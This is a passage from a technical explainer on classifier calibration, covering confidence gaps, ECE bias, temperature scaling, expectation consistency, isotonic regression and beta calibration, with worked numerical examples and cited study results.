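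$$\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.67^2} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

A gap of about 1.2 points after recalibration is therefore normal, even when the method works as intended. A classifier that started with a gap of half a point may well end up worse after recalibration on 1,000 cases. A larger test set reduces only the second term.

The $z$ test on the test set treats the recalibrated classifier as fixed, so it does not account for noise from the calibration set. A significant result shows that this particular fit is miscalibrated. To find out whether the method itself causes the miscalibration, it must be fitted again on other calibration sets.

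*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports repeated recalibration fits for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using five random calibration subsets of each size and the same 5,000 test images. The expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling rose from 1.1% with 5,000 calibration images to 2.4% with 250. For two methods more flexible than temperature scaling, it rose from about 1% to about 3.5%.

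Recalibration methods with more parameters generally need more calibration data. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, so with 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, while temperature scaling has one. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compares methods on 65 datasets and reports that matrix scaling overfitted badly and made test performance worse on almost half of them.

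### Why binned ECE is too high in small samples

Sampling noise pushes the gap up as often as down, so its average over many test sets is correct. The same noise makes the ECE too high on average. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) attributes this bias to the absolute value in the ECE. Accuracy and confidence in a bin always differ a little by chance, and the absolute value counts every difference as positive. If the 2,000 cases at 90% confidence fall into ten bins of 200, each bin's accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 1.7%.

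Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating classifiers with a known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a calibration error of 2% took over 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width.

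The bias can also lead researchers to the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues chose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression for ten image classifiers. Choices based on the ordinary ECE matched those based on a more careful estimate for only three classifiers, while choices based on an alternative that adapts the number of bins to the data matched for seven. In the *V-ECE* experiments, Berta and colleagues found that most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same two-class data were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of their held-out method.

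*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides a real example from Laya, a model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each option in a list. The 1,065 test items fall into four groups by question type and number of options. For each group, the two Intel researchers simulated the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. The last column below adds the size of the plain $z$, calculated from their published averages. This size is a lower limit because the averages give only an upper limit on the variance.

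| Group | Items | Confidence gap | ECE | ECE exceeded by chance 5% of the time | Size of z, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | −5.4 points | 5.4% | 5.2% | 2.9 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | +22.5 points | 22.5% | 3.6% | 16.5 |
| Score, 3–5 levels | 89 | +8.3 points | 13.7% | 13.8% | 1.7 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −11.7 points | 15.4% | 19.5% | 1.6 |

The 25 yes-or-no items have an ECE of 15%, which could be due to chance. In the largest group, the ECE is barely above its chance level, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy is clearly different from zero. The gap is more sensitive than ECE when most errors are in the same direction.

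### Overfitting in a sample of 1,065 items

Khan and Misri also measured how much of each method's improvement is lost on new items. They fitted each method separately within each group, because using a single temperature for all items had raised the overall ECE from 7.3% to 17.3%. They then tested each method on held-out items by cross-fitting, the five-part procedure from Berta and colleagues' *V-ECE*. "Optimism" is the ECE on held-out items minus the ECE when the same items are used for fitting and testing. All figures are unweighted averages over the four groups, and the starting ECE was 14.3%.

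| Method | ECE, same items | ECE, held-out items | Optimism | Held-out ECE, average of ten random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.4% | 7.3% | −0.1 points | 7.8% |
| Platt scaling (a two-parameter curve) | 3.5% | 7.8% | 4.3 points | 4.6% |
| Histogram binning | 0.0% | 5.9% | 5.9 points | 7.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0% | 10.8% | 10.8 points | 7.4% |

Isotonic regression and histogram binning always have an ECE of zero on the data used to fit them, because each value they output is the accuracy of the items that receive it. For these two methods, ECE on the calibration set therefore gives no information about how well calibrated the classifier will be on new data.

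However, the 10.8 points for isotonic regression depend on a single random split. Over ten splits, its held-out ECE averaged 7.4%, slightly lower than that of temperature scaling. Much of the instability comes from the 25 yes-or-no items, which count for a quarter of the average and received only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 from isotonic regression. The items are also synthetic, with texts and labels generated by a language model.

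Khan and Misri show the effect of calibration-set size more directly by limiting the number of fitting items per group. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 8.9% with ten items per group, but only 7.8% with 320. Platt scaling needed 20 items per group to bring the ECE below 65% of its starting value, histogram binning needed 40 and isotonic regression needed 80. With 320, Platt scaling was the best of the four at 4.6%. A flexible method can thus need a larger calibration set to outperform a simpler one.

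Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, also found isotonic regression less stable than temperature scaling. The paper does not give the sizes of the calibration sets, so it is unclear whether a shortage of data caused the difference.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Much of the noise disappears when two methods are tested on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this to an exam: a score of 60% against 50% means more if both students answered the same questions. For the confidence gap, the advantage can be dramatic. If two recalibration methods leave the predicted classes unchanged, the outcome of each case is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

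$$d_i^A - d_i^B = \hat p_i^A - \hat p_i^B$$

Suppose method A leaves a gap of +0.5 points and method B a gap of +1.5 points on the 2,000 test cases. If the methods were tested on separate sets of that size, the 1-point difference would have a standard error of 0.95 points and mean little. On the same cases, if the difference in confidence between the methods has a standard deviation of 2 points across cases, the standard error is below 0.05 points, and B is certainly the more confident method.

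It is less certain that A is better calibrated than B. Both gaps use the same measured accuracy, and if the true accuracy is more than 1 point higher, B's average confidence is closer to it. A 1-point error in the measured accuracy is only 1.5 standard errors.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compare Brier scores before and after recalibration on the same test predictions. Recalibration cannot improve how well a classifier separates the classes, so any true reduction in the score must come from better calibration. They ran nearly 2,000 experiments and, where they had enough datasets, computed confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets. They report the ECE but do not rank methods by it, because it favours methods that use bins.

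Pairing removes only the noise that the methods share. A comparison on one split still depends on which cases are in the calibration set. In Khan and Misri's experiment, histogram binning was best on the first split, but Platt scaling was best over ten splits. The random seed used in training also matters. Khan and Misri trained one version of Laya four times, and its ECE before recalibration ranged from 5.1% to 6.4%. After temperature scaling, three of the four models had an ECE between 2.6% and 3.0%, but the fourth was still at 5.4%.

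## How does temperature scaling change the gap?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so it changes the classifier's confidence but not the order of the classes. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and the confidence gap changes by the same amount as the average confidence. Developers usually choose the temperature that minimizes log loss, which generally leaves a small gap.

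### From logits to scaled probabilities

With temperature $T$, the probability of class $k$ becomes

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the photograph of the cat, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, different temperatures give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 65.9% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 30.4% | 19.4% |
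| 10 | 36.6% | 33.1% | 30.3% |

Raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same table, so temperature scaling also works for classifiers that output only probabilities. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues fitted every method using only the probabilities. Where they also had the raw logits, this was never significantly worse than using the logits.

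Confidence approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, and $1/K$ (one third for the cat) as the temperature grows. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, proves for two classes that average confidence falls continuously and strictly between these limits as the temperature rises, so each value in between belongs to exactly one temperature. One of Khandale's test classifiers separates animals from artefacts in CIFAR-10 photographs, with an error rate of 1.45% at every temperature. Its average confidence was 99.9% at a temperature of 0.25 and 81.0% at a temperature of 5, so its gap was +1.3 points at the lower temperature and −17.5 points at the higher one.

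### The condition for the lowest log loss

The calculation is easier with $\beta = 1/T$, which multiplies the logits instead of dividing them. Over $n$ calibration examples, the log loss is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ij}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

where $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit of the true class of example $i$. Its slope is

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik} z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

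The slope increases with $\beta$ because its derivative is the average variance of the logits under the probabilities $q$, and a variance is never negative. The log loss is therefore convex in $1/T$. It is not convex in $T$, because it levels off at $\ln K$ at high temperatures, and a convex function cannot level off after rising from a minimum.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that existing programs, which searched over $T$ with a general-purpose optimiser, sometimes settled on a slightly poor value. They propose bisection on the slope of the loss with respect to $\beta = 1/T$ instead. If the slope is positive at the midpoint of an interval, the best $\beta$ lies in the lower half, otherwise in the upper half, and the program repeats this until the interval is tiny. On tabular data, this was faster than three existing programs and gave a lower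 test loss.

At the minimum the slope is zero, which means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik} z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is the average expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. Guo and colleagues show that, of the many sets of probabilities that satisfy this equation, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread.

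Entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, is the log loss a classifier would have on average if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident network's average entropy is lower than its actual log loss. Temperature scaling removes this difference on the calibration set, because the two are equal at the best temperature. Guo and colleagues found that as a network trained on CIFAR-100, its entropy kept falling while the best temperature kept rising.

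A zero confidence gap would instead require the expected accuracy to equal the actual accuracy, and a single temperature usually cannot satisfy both conditions.

### A worked example with two margins

If the two logits of a binary classifier differ by a margin $m$, its confidence at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. Suppose half of the cases have a margin of 1 and an accuracy of 60%, and the other half have a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 90%, so overall accuracy is 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) below uses one bin for each margin.

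| Choice of temperature | T | Confidence at margin 1 | Confidence at margin 4 | Average confidence | Gap | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 85.7% | +10.7 points | 10.7% | 0.566 |
| Lowest log loss | 1.89 | 62.9% | 89.3% | 76.1% | +1.1 points | 1.8% | 0.500 |
| Zero gap | 2.02 | 62.1% | 87.9% | 75.0% | 0 | 2.1% | 0.501 |

Minimising the log loss removes about nine tenths of the gap and leaves 1.1 points of overconfidence. The reason becomes clear when the condition for the minimum is written for two classes. Only differences between logits matter, so the lower logit can be set to zero and the higher one to $m$. The expected logit is then $m$ times the confidence, and the true-class logit is $m$ for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one. The condition becomes

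$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\bigl(\hat q_i - \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\bigr) = 0$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the scaled confidence. Without the factor $m_i$, this would be the condition for a zero gap. With it, an error at a margin of 4 counts four times as much as an error of the same size at a margin of 1. In the example, the classifier remains overconfident by 2.9 points at the small margin and underconfident by 0.7 points at the large one, and 1 × 2.9 equals 4 × 0.7 before rounding.

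The same weight appears in *The Verification Tax* (2026), which gives the derivative of the two-class log likelihood as the probability's error times its logit. A small change in $1/T$ moves a margin of 4 four times as far as a margin of 1, so cases with large margins have more influence on where the log loss is lowest.

In this example, the temperature with a zero gap has a slightly higher ECE than the one with the lowest log loss, 2.1% against 1.8%. Its gap is zero because the errors at the two margins are equal and opposite. The two temperatures also have almost the same log loss, so a sample of ordinary size cannot reliably separate them. They differ by only 0.13, and with 1,000 calibration cases the large-sample formulas give standard errors of about 0.12 for the temperature with the lowest log loss and 0.16 for the one with a zero gap.

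Temperature scaling can reduce ECE greatly on real networks. For the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues, it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports less encouraging results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Log loss, which the fitting procedure minimises, improved the most. For ordinarily trained networks, average ECE improved in almost every case, but most changes were within one standard deviation.

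### Expectation consistency

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature that makes the gap on the calibration set exactly zero. Their method first runs the trained network on the calibration set, stores the logits and computes the accuracy. It then searches by bisection for the temperature at which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, q_{ik}(T) = \text{accuracy}$$

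The temperature must rise if average confidence is still above the accuracy and fall if it is below. The network then uses the resulting temperature for all new inputs. The search takes about as much computation as minimising the log loss.

As the temperature grows, average confidence over $K$ classes tends to $1/K$, so the method works only if accuracy is above $1/K$ and below 100%. The paper's claim that a solution always exists is wrong because it rests on average confidence tending to zero. The lower limit hardly matters with 100 classes, where it is 1%, but with two classes it is 50%, and accuracy on a difficult group of inputs can fall below that. In the CivilComments group with 44.8% accuracy, no temperature could bring the gap below +5.2 points.

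Clarté and colleagues justify the method with a property of ideal Bayesian prediction. If a statistician knew how the data arose, except for the parameter values, and averaged predictions over all plausible values, the average confidence would equal the accuracy. Statistical physicists call this equality the Nishimori condition. Clarté and colleagues impose it on an ordinary network, where it does not guarantee calibration.

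They compared the two ways of choosing a temperature on eight image classifiers:

| Dataset | Network | T, lowest log loss | T, zero gap | ECE before | ECE, lowest log loss | ECE, zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet20 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
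| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet56 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 14% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | RepVGG-A2 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

All the temperatures are above 1, so every network was overconfident before scaling. In six of the eight rows, the zero-gap temperature is higher than the one that minimises the log loss. Average confidence falls as the temperature rises, so minimising the log loss must have left these six networks slightly overconfident on the calibration set, as in the two-margin example. It left the SVHN network slightly underconfident.

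Expectation consistency never has the higher ECE in this table, but its advantage is at most half a point. The Brier scores of the two methods differ by at most 0.3 points. Clarté and colleagues call the differences very minor. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, they also plotted the ECE against the temperature and found that neither method came close to the lowest point of the curve.

The methods differ more in a synthetic setting, where Clarté and colleagues could calculate the calibration error from theory. They fitted a logistic regression to random inputs with two classes. In one version, the true probability of the positive class followed the S-shaped curve that logistic regression assumes. In another it rose in a straight line from 0 to 1, and in a third it jumped from 0 to ½ and then to 1. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every case, though only by about 0.01 points with the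 S-shaped curve. With the jumps, the two methods' temperatures differed by around 30% when there were 20 training examples per input dimension. In one example, the ECE fell from 2.1% to 1.2% at a temperature of 1.24, which gave the lowest log loss, and to 1.0% at a temperature of 1.35, which closed the gap.

Their explanation is that minimising the log loss amounts to assuming that a softmax model generated the labels, so the fit suffers when that assumption is false. This is plausible for the cases they studied, but expectation consistency is not always better. The softmax assumption is also false in the two-margin example, where the zero-gap temperature has the higher ECE.

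A stronger reason to choose the temperature that gives a zero gap is to estimate accuracy from average confidence, for example on new data without labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) chooses its temperature this way for that purpose. The temperature with the lowest log loss is the more natural choice when individual probabilities matter most.

### Temperatures below 1

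A temperature below 1 raises every confidence and so corrects underconfidence. One sentence in the paper by Clarté and colleagues swaps the effects of temperatures above and below 1. If every prediction has a margin of 1, the confidence is 73.1%. With an accuracy of 80%, the gap is −6.9 points, and a temperature of 0.72 closes it. Because all the margins are equal, the weights in the log loss condition cancel, so minimising the log loss gives the same temperature as expectation consistency.

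Ensembles often need such a correction. Suppose one network gives cat a probability of 90% and dog 10%, while another gives cat 30% and dog 70%. Their average confidence is 80%, but averaging their probabilities gives 60% for cat and 40% for dog, so the ensemble's confidence is only 60%. Averaging probabilities never raises confidence above the members' average, and it usually improves accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident.

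*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that when each network had its own temperature, the individual networks were close to calibrated but the ensemble was underconfident. Fitting a single temperature to the ensemble's predictions left the individual networks slightly overconfident and the ensemble nearly calibrated. Developers should therefore fit the temperature to the output they will use.

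Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, makes the underconfidence worse. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding Mixup to an ensemble consistently worsened calibration for three ensemble methods. Like label smoothing, Mixup's blended labels discourage high confidence during training, and averaging the ensemble members' predictions then lowers confidence further. A modified form of Mixup reduced the problem, and temperature scaling further improved calibration on test data.

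### Errors in both directions

A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot lower confidence in the overconfident predictions and raise it in the underconfident ones at once. Suppose the earlier classifier whose errors cancel has two classes. Its accuracy is 70% at 90% confidence and 80% at 60% confidence. The gap is already zero, so expectation consistency leaves the temperature at 1 and the ECE at 20%.

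Minimising the log loss gives a temperature of about 2.04. The confidences fall to 74.6% and 55.0%, and the ECE falls to 14.8%. But average confidence is now 64.8% against an accuracy of 75%, so temperature scaling has created a gap of −10.2 points where there was none. The errors at 90% confidence outweigh those at 60% because their margins are larger. An analyst who looked only at the gap would conclude that recalibration had damaged the classifier, although its log loss and ECE had both improved.

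RepVGG-A2, in the table above, is probably overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Closing its gap on the calibration set reduced its ECE only from 5.3% to 4.4%. If its gap on the test images was also near zero, the remaining ECE consisted of about 2.2 points of overconfidence and 2.2 points of underconfidence.

The opposite errors may also come from different kinds of input. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose among listed options, fits temperatures to questions pooled from several sources. Questions of the same type share one temperature, which cannot correct both an overconfident source and an underconfident one, so the study reports ECE separately for each source. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature per group for a similar reason.

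*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* also proposes one temperature per predicted class. Each temperature makes average confidence match accuracy among the calibration examples that received that prediction. The method chooses the temperature from the predicted class, so it doesn't need a new input's true class. But if only 20 calibration examples received a given prediction, the accuracy estimate for that class is very uncertain. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) gives each input its own temperature.

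A single temperature leaves more miscalibration in some classifiers than in others. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds a constant. The fitted factors were nearly equal, so vector scaling did almost the same thing as temperature scaling. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found larger gains over temperature scaling. Averaged over three sets of multi-class experiments, matrix scaling with penalties against overfitting came first, followed by penalised vector scaling and then ordinary vector scaling. Without suitable penalties, matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling.

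### Ensemble temperature scaling

*Mix-n-Match* (2020) aims for a method that is more flexible than temperature scaling but still preserves accuracy and needs little data. Its ensemble temperature scaling does not require an ensemble of networks. It averages three versions of the same prediction:

$$q_k^{\text{ETS}} = w_1\, q_k(T) + w_2\, p_k + w_3\, \frac{1}{K}$$

The recalibrated probability is a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probability, the original probability and an equal probability for every class, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues describe fitting the temperature and the weights together by minimising the log loss. They interpret the last two components as a form of regularisation that helps most when the calibration set is small.

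Mixing in equal probabilities caps confidence, so ensemble temperature scaling can correct some errors that a temperature alone cannot. If accuracy in the two-margin example is instead 70% at a margin of 1 and 85% at a margin of 4, temperature scaling by log loss gives a temperature of 2.10 and confidences of 61.7% and 87.1%. The classifier goes from overconfident by 8.2 points to underconfident by 3.1. Ensemble temperature scaling can match both accuracies exactly, for instance with a temperature of 0.78 and weights of 71% on the scaled probabilities and 29% on the equal ones. The low temperature raises confidence at the small margin, while the equal probabilities keep confidence below about 85.4% at any margin.

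In the original example, with accuracies of 60% and 90%, the extra parts do not help. To match both accuracies, confidence would have to exceed 50% by exactly four times as much at the large margin as at the small one. This ratio is below four for both the scaled and the original probabilities, and mixing in equal probabilities leaves it unchanged because both excesses shrink by the same factor. Some overconfidence at the small margin or underconfidence at the large one therefore remains.

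## How do isotonic regression and beta calibration change the gap?

Temperature scaling has a single parameter and usually leaves a small confidence gap on the calibration set. Isotonic regression and beta calibration are more flexible and can remove that gap completely. Both methods correct a single probability, so the developer has to choose which one. Correcting the confidence closes the gap, but correcting the probability of a particular class may not.

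### Isotonic regression

Suppose a two-class classifier gives five calibration examples the scores below, where a score is its probability for class 1:

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last row comes from isotonic regression, which finds the values closest to the labels that never fall as the score rises:

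$$\min_{m_1,\dots,m_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - m_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_1 \le m_2 \le \dots \le m_n$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes these values. It starts with the labels, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and searches for a value higher than the next one. The second value, 1, is higher than the third, 0, so the algorithm pools the two into a block and gives both their average, 0.5. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. They never fall, so the algorithm stops.

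Sometimes a new average is lower than the value of the block before it, so the two blocks are pooled as well. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, pooling the third and fourth values gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The second value is now higher than the third, so it joins the block and all three become 2/3. Each block takes the average of its labels because that constant minimizes the squared error.

The blocks are bins, as in histogram binning, but the developer does not have to choose how many there are. Their number can grow with the sample (*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, 2025). When a new score falls between two calibration scores, the program that Kull, Silva Filho and Flach used in *Beyond sigmoids* (2017) draws a straight line between the two fitted values, so a score of 0.65 would get a probability of 0.75.

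Pooling gives every example in a block the average of the block's labels, so the fitted probabilities and the labels have the same sum within each block and therefore overall. In the example, both add up to 3. The average fitted probability is therefore 60%, equal to the share of class 1, whereas the original scores averaged 56%.

### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

If the highest-scoring calibration example belongs to class 1, isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1. If the lowest-scoring one belongs to class 0, it gets a probability of 0. In the example, a new input with a score of 0.95 would get a probability of 1 based on only two calibration examples. If that input belonged to class 0, its Brier score would be 2, the maximum, and its log loss would be infinite, which would make the average log loss over the test set infinite too.

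Many programs replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range. With a limit of $10^{-15}$, the log loss of this one mistake is 34.5, which still adds 0.035 to the average over 1,000 test cases.

Venn–Abers calibration solves the problem differently, by running isotonic regression twice for each new input. One run adds the input to the calibration set as class 0 and gives it a probability $p_0$, and the other adds it as class 1 and gives it $p_1$. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, combine the two as

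$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

For the score of 0.95, adding a 0 makes the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The algorithm pools the last three, so $p_0$ is 2/3. Adding a 1 gives $p_1 = 1$. The combined probability is 75% instead of 100%. It can never be exactly 0 or 1, because $p_0$ is always below 1 and $p_1$ always above 0.

### The beta calibration curve

Kull and colleagues derive beta calibration from an assumption about the scores. Within each class, the classifier's probability $p$ for class 1 follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. If the classes are equally common, the correct odds of class 1 at a given score are the density for class 1 divided by the density for class 0:

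$$\frac{f_1(p)}{f_0(p)} = e^{c}\,\frac{p^{a}}{(1-p)^{b}}, \qquad a = \alpha_1 - \alpha_0, \quad b = \beta_0 - \beta_1$$

Here $e^c$ collects the constants that make each density integrate to one. Taking logarithms and turning the odds back into a probability gives the calibration curve:

$$q = \sigma\bigl(a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the density is $3p^2$ for class 1 and $2(1-p)$ for class 0, so that $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $e^c = 1.5$. At a score of 0.5, the densities are 0.75 and 1, so the odds are 0.75 and the corrected probability is 43%.

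Unequal class sizes multiply the odds by the ratio of the sizes, which only changes $c$. The curve is correct whenever the ratio of the two densities has this form, even if the scores do not exactly follow beta distributions.

The parameter $a$ mainly controls the low scores, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to zero near $p = 0$, and $b$ mainly controls the high scores, because $\ln p$ is close to zero near $p = 1$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, a score of 99% falls to 91%, while a score of 1% hardly changes. The intercept $c$ shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the curve leaves every probability unchanged.

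Fitting the curve takes one ordinary logistic regression, with $\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ as the inputs and the label as the target. Both $a$ and $b$ must be at least zero, because otherwise the curve could fall as the score rises.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling as special cases

When $a = b$, the two logarithms combine into the log-odds of the original probability:

$$q = \sigma\Bigl(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + c\Bigr)$$

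This is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds, which for a two-class network are the difference between its logits. If $c$ is also zero, it is temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/a$.

Kull and colleagues give an example in which this simplest correction is exactly right. The naive Bayes classifier treats its inputs as independent evidence. Suppose one piece of evidence justifies a probability of 80%, but the data contain three copies of it. Naive Bayes counts it three times and outputs $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or 98.5%. Beta calibration with $a = b = 1/3$ and $c = 0$, equivalent to a temperature of 3, restores the 80%.

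Some programs apply Platt scaling to the probability itself, as $\sigma(\gamma p + \delta)$. This version is not a special case of beta calibration. No choice of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ leaves all probabilities unchanged, so this version can make a well-calibrated classifier less well calibrated. Berta and colleagues test the two versions separately in *CalArena*.

### Why the intercept makes the averages match

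Beta calibration chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. Increasing $c$ slightly adds the same amount to the log-odds of every example. The resulting change in the total log loss is proportional to $\sum_i (q_i - y_i)$, which must be zero at the minimum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The average fitted probability therefore equals the observed frequency, whatever the shape of the true curve. The same is true of Platt scaling, which also has an intercept. Temperature scaling has no intercept, and its fitting condition weights each error by the margin, so it can leave a gap. A penalty on $c$ would make the match only approximate, but a penalty on $a$ or $b$ would not affect it.

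Beta calibration matches only the overall average exactly, whereas isotonic regression also matches the average within each block. If the beta curve has the wrong shape, it can be too high for some scores and too low for others.

### Correcting the confidence or the probability of class 1

Suppose the developer fits either method to the classifier's confidence, labeling each calibration example 1 if the predicted class was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average label is then the accuracy, and the average output is the average confidence after recalibration. Both methods make these two averages equal on the calibration set, so the confidence gap there is exactly zero. On new data, sampling noise will usually bring back a small gap.

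This use does not change the predicted class, so the corrected confidence can fall below 50% even with two classes, which is impossible with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling could not bring the gap below +5.2 points for the CivilComments group with 44.8% accuracy, but a fit to the group's own comments could close it.

Recalibration can leave every prediction with the same confidence, even when the gap is zero. The classifier whose errors cancel is right 70% of the time at 90% confidence and 80% of the time at 60% confidence. Isotonic regression cannot give the more confident predictions a lower value than the others, so it gives them all 75%. Beta calibration does the same when $a$ and $b$ are constrained to be at least zero. The gap and the expected calibration error (ECE) are then both zero.

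The developer can instead feed in the probability of class 1 and use the true class as the label. The average probability of class 1 then equals the share of class 1, but we can infer little about confidence from this. The atrial fibrillation classifier described earlier, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, is overconfident by 10 points even though its average is already the correct 50%, so adjusting $c$ alone would change nothing.

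Beta calibration can correct this classifier because it also adjusts $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 0.63$ and $c = 0$, it gives exactly 0.8 and 0.2. With more than a few distinct scores, however, a three-parameter curve usually cannot match every rate, and a gap may remain. If the averages for class 1 match, errors among the cases predicted as class 1 must offset those among the cases predicted as class 0, and the gap is

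$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i:\,q_i \ge 1/2} (q_i - y_i)$$

So the gap is zero only if the average predicted probability of class 1 also matches the frequency of class 1 among the cases predicted as class 1. The two-margin example fails this condition if its cases are split evenly between the two predicted classes. By symmetry, fitting beta calibration then gives $a = b$ and $c = 0$, so it is identical to temperature scaling and leaves the same gap of +1.1 points. Beta calibration closes the gap if it is instead fitted to whether each prediction is right.

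Isotonic regression closes the gap on the calibration set, whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident, if the classifier takes its label from the corrected probability. In a block where the corrected probability of class 1 is 70%, the classifier predicts class 1 with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. In a block where that probability is 20%, it predicts class 0 with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time.

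### Evidence from two-class problems

Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 41 datasets, where the task was to separate the largest class from all others combined. They tested seven classifiers, including naive Bayes, random forests and a small neural network. No method was ever significantly better than beta calibration. For the neural network and three of the other classifiers, beta calibration had a significantly lower log loss than isotonic regression, Platt scaling and no recalibration. They applied Platt scaling to the probability itself, which explains part of its disadvantage. On a small sonar dataset, one boosted classifier had a log loss of 0.94 before recalibration, 0.49 after isotonic regression, 0.44 after Platt scaling and 0.40 after beta calibration.

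Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers on newer two-class tabular tasks. On average, Venn–Abers calibration reduced log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration improved log loss most often, in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for Venn–Abers and 50% for Platt scaling.

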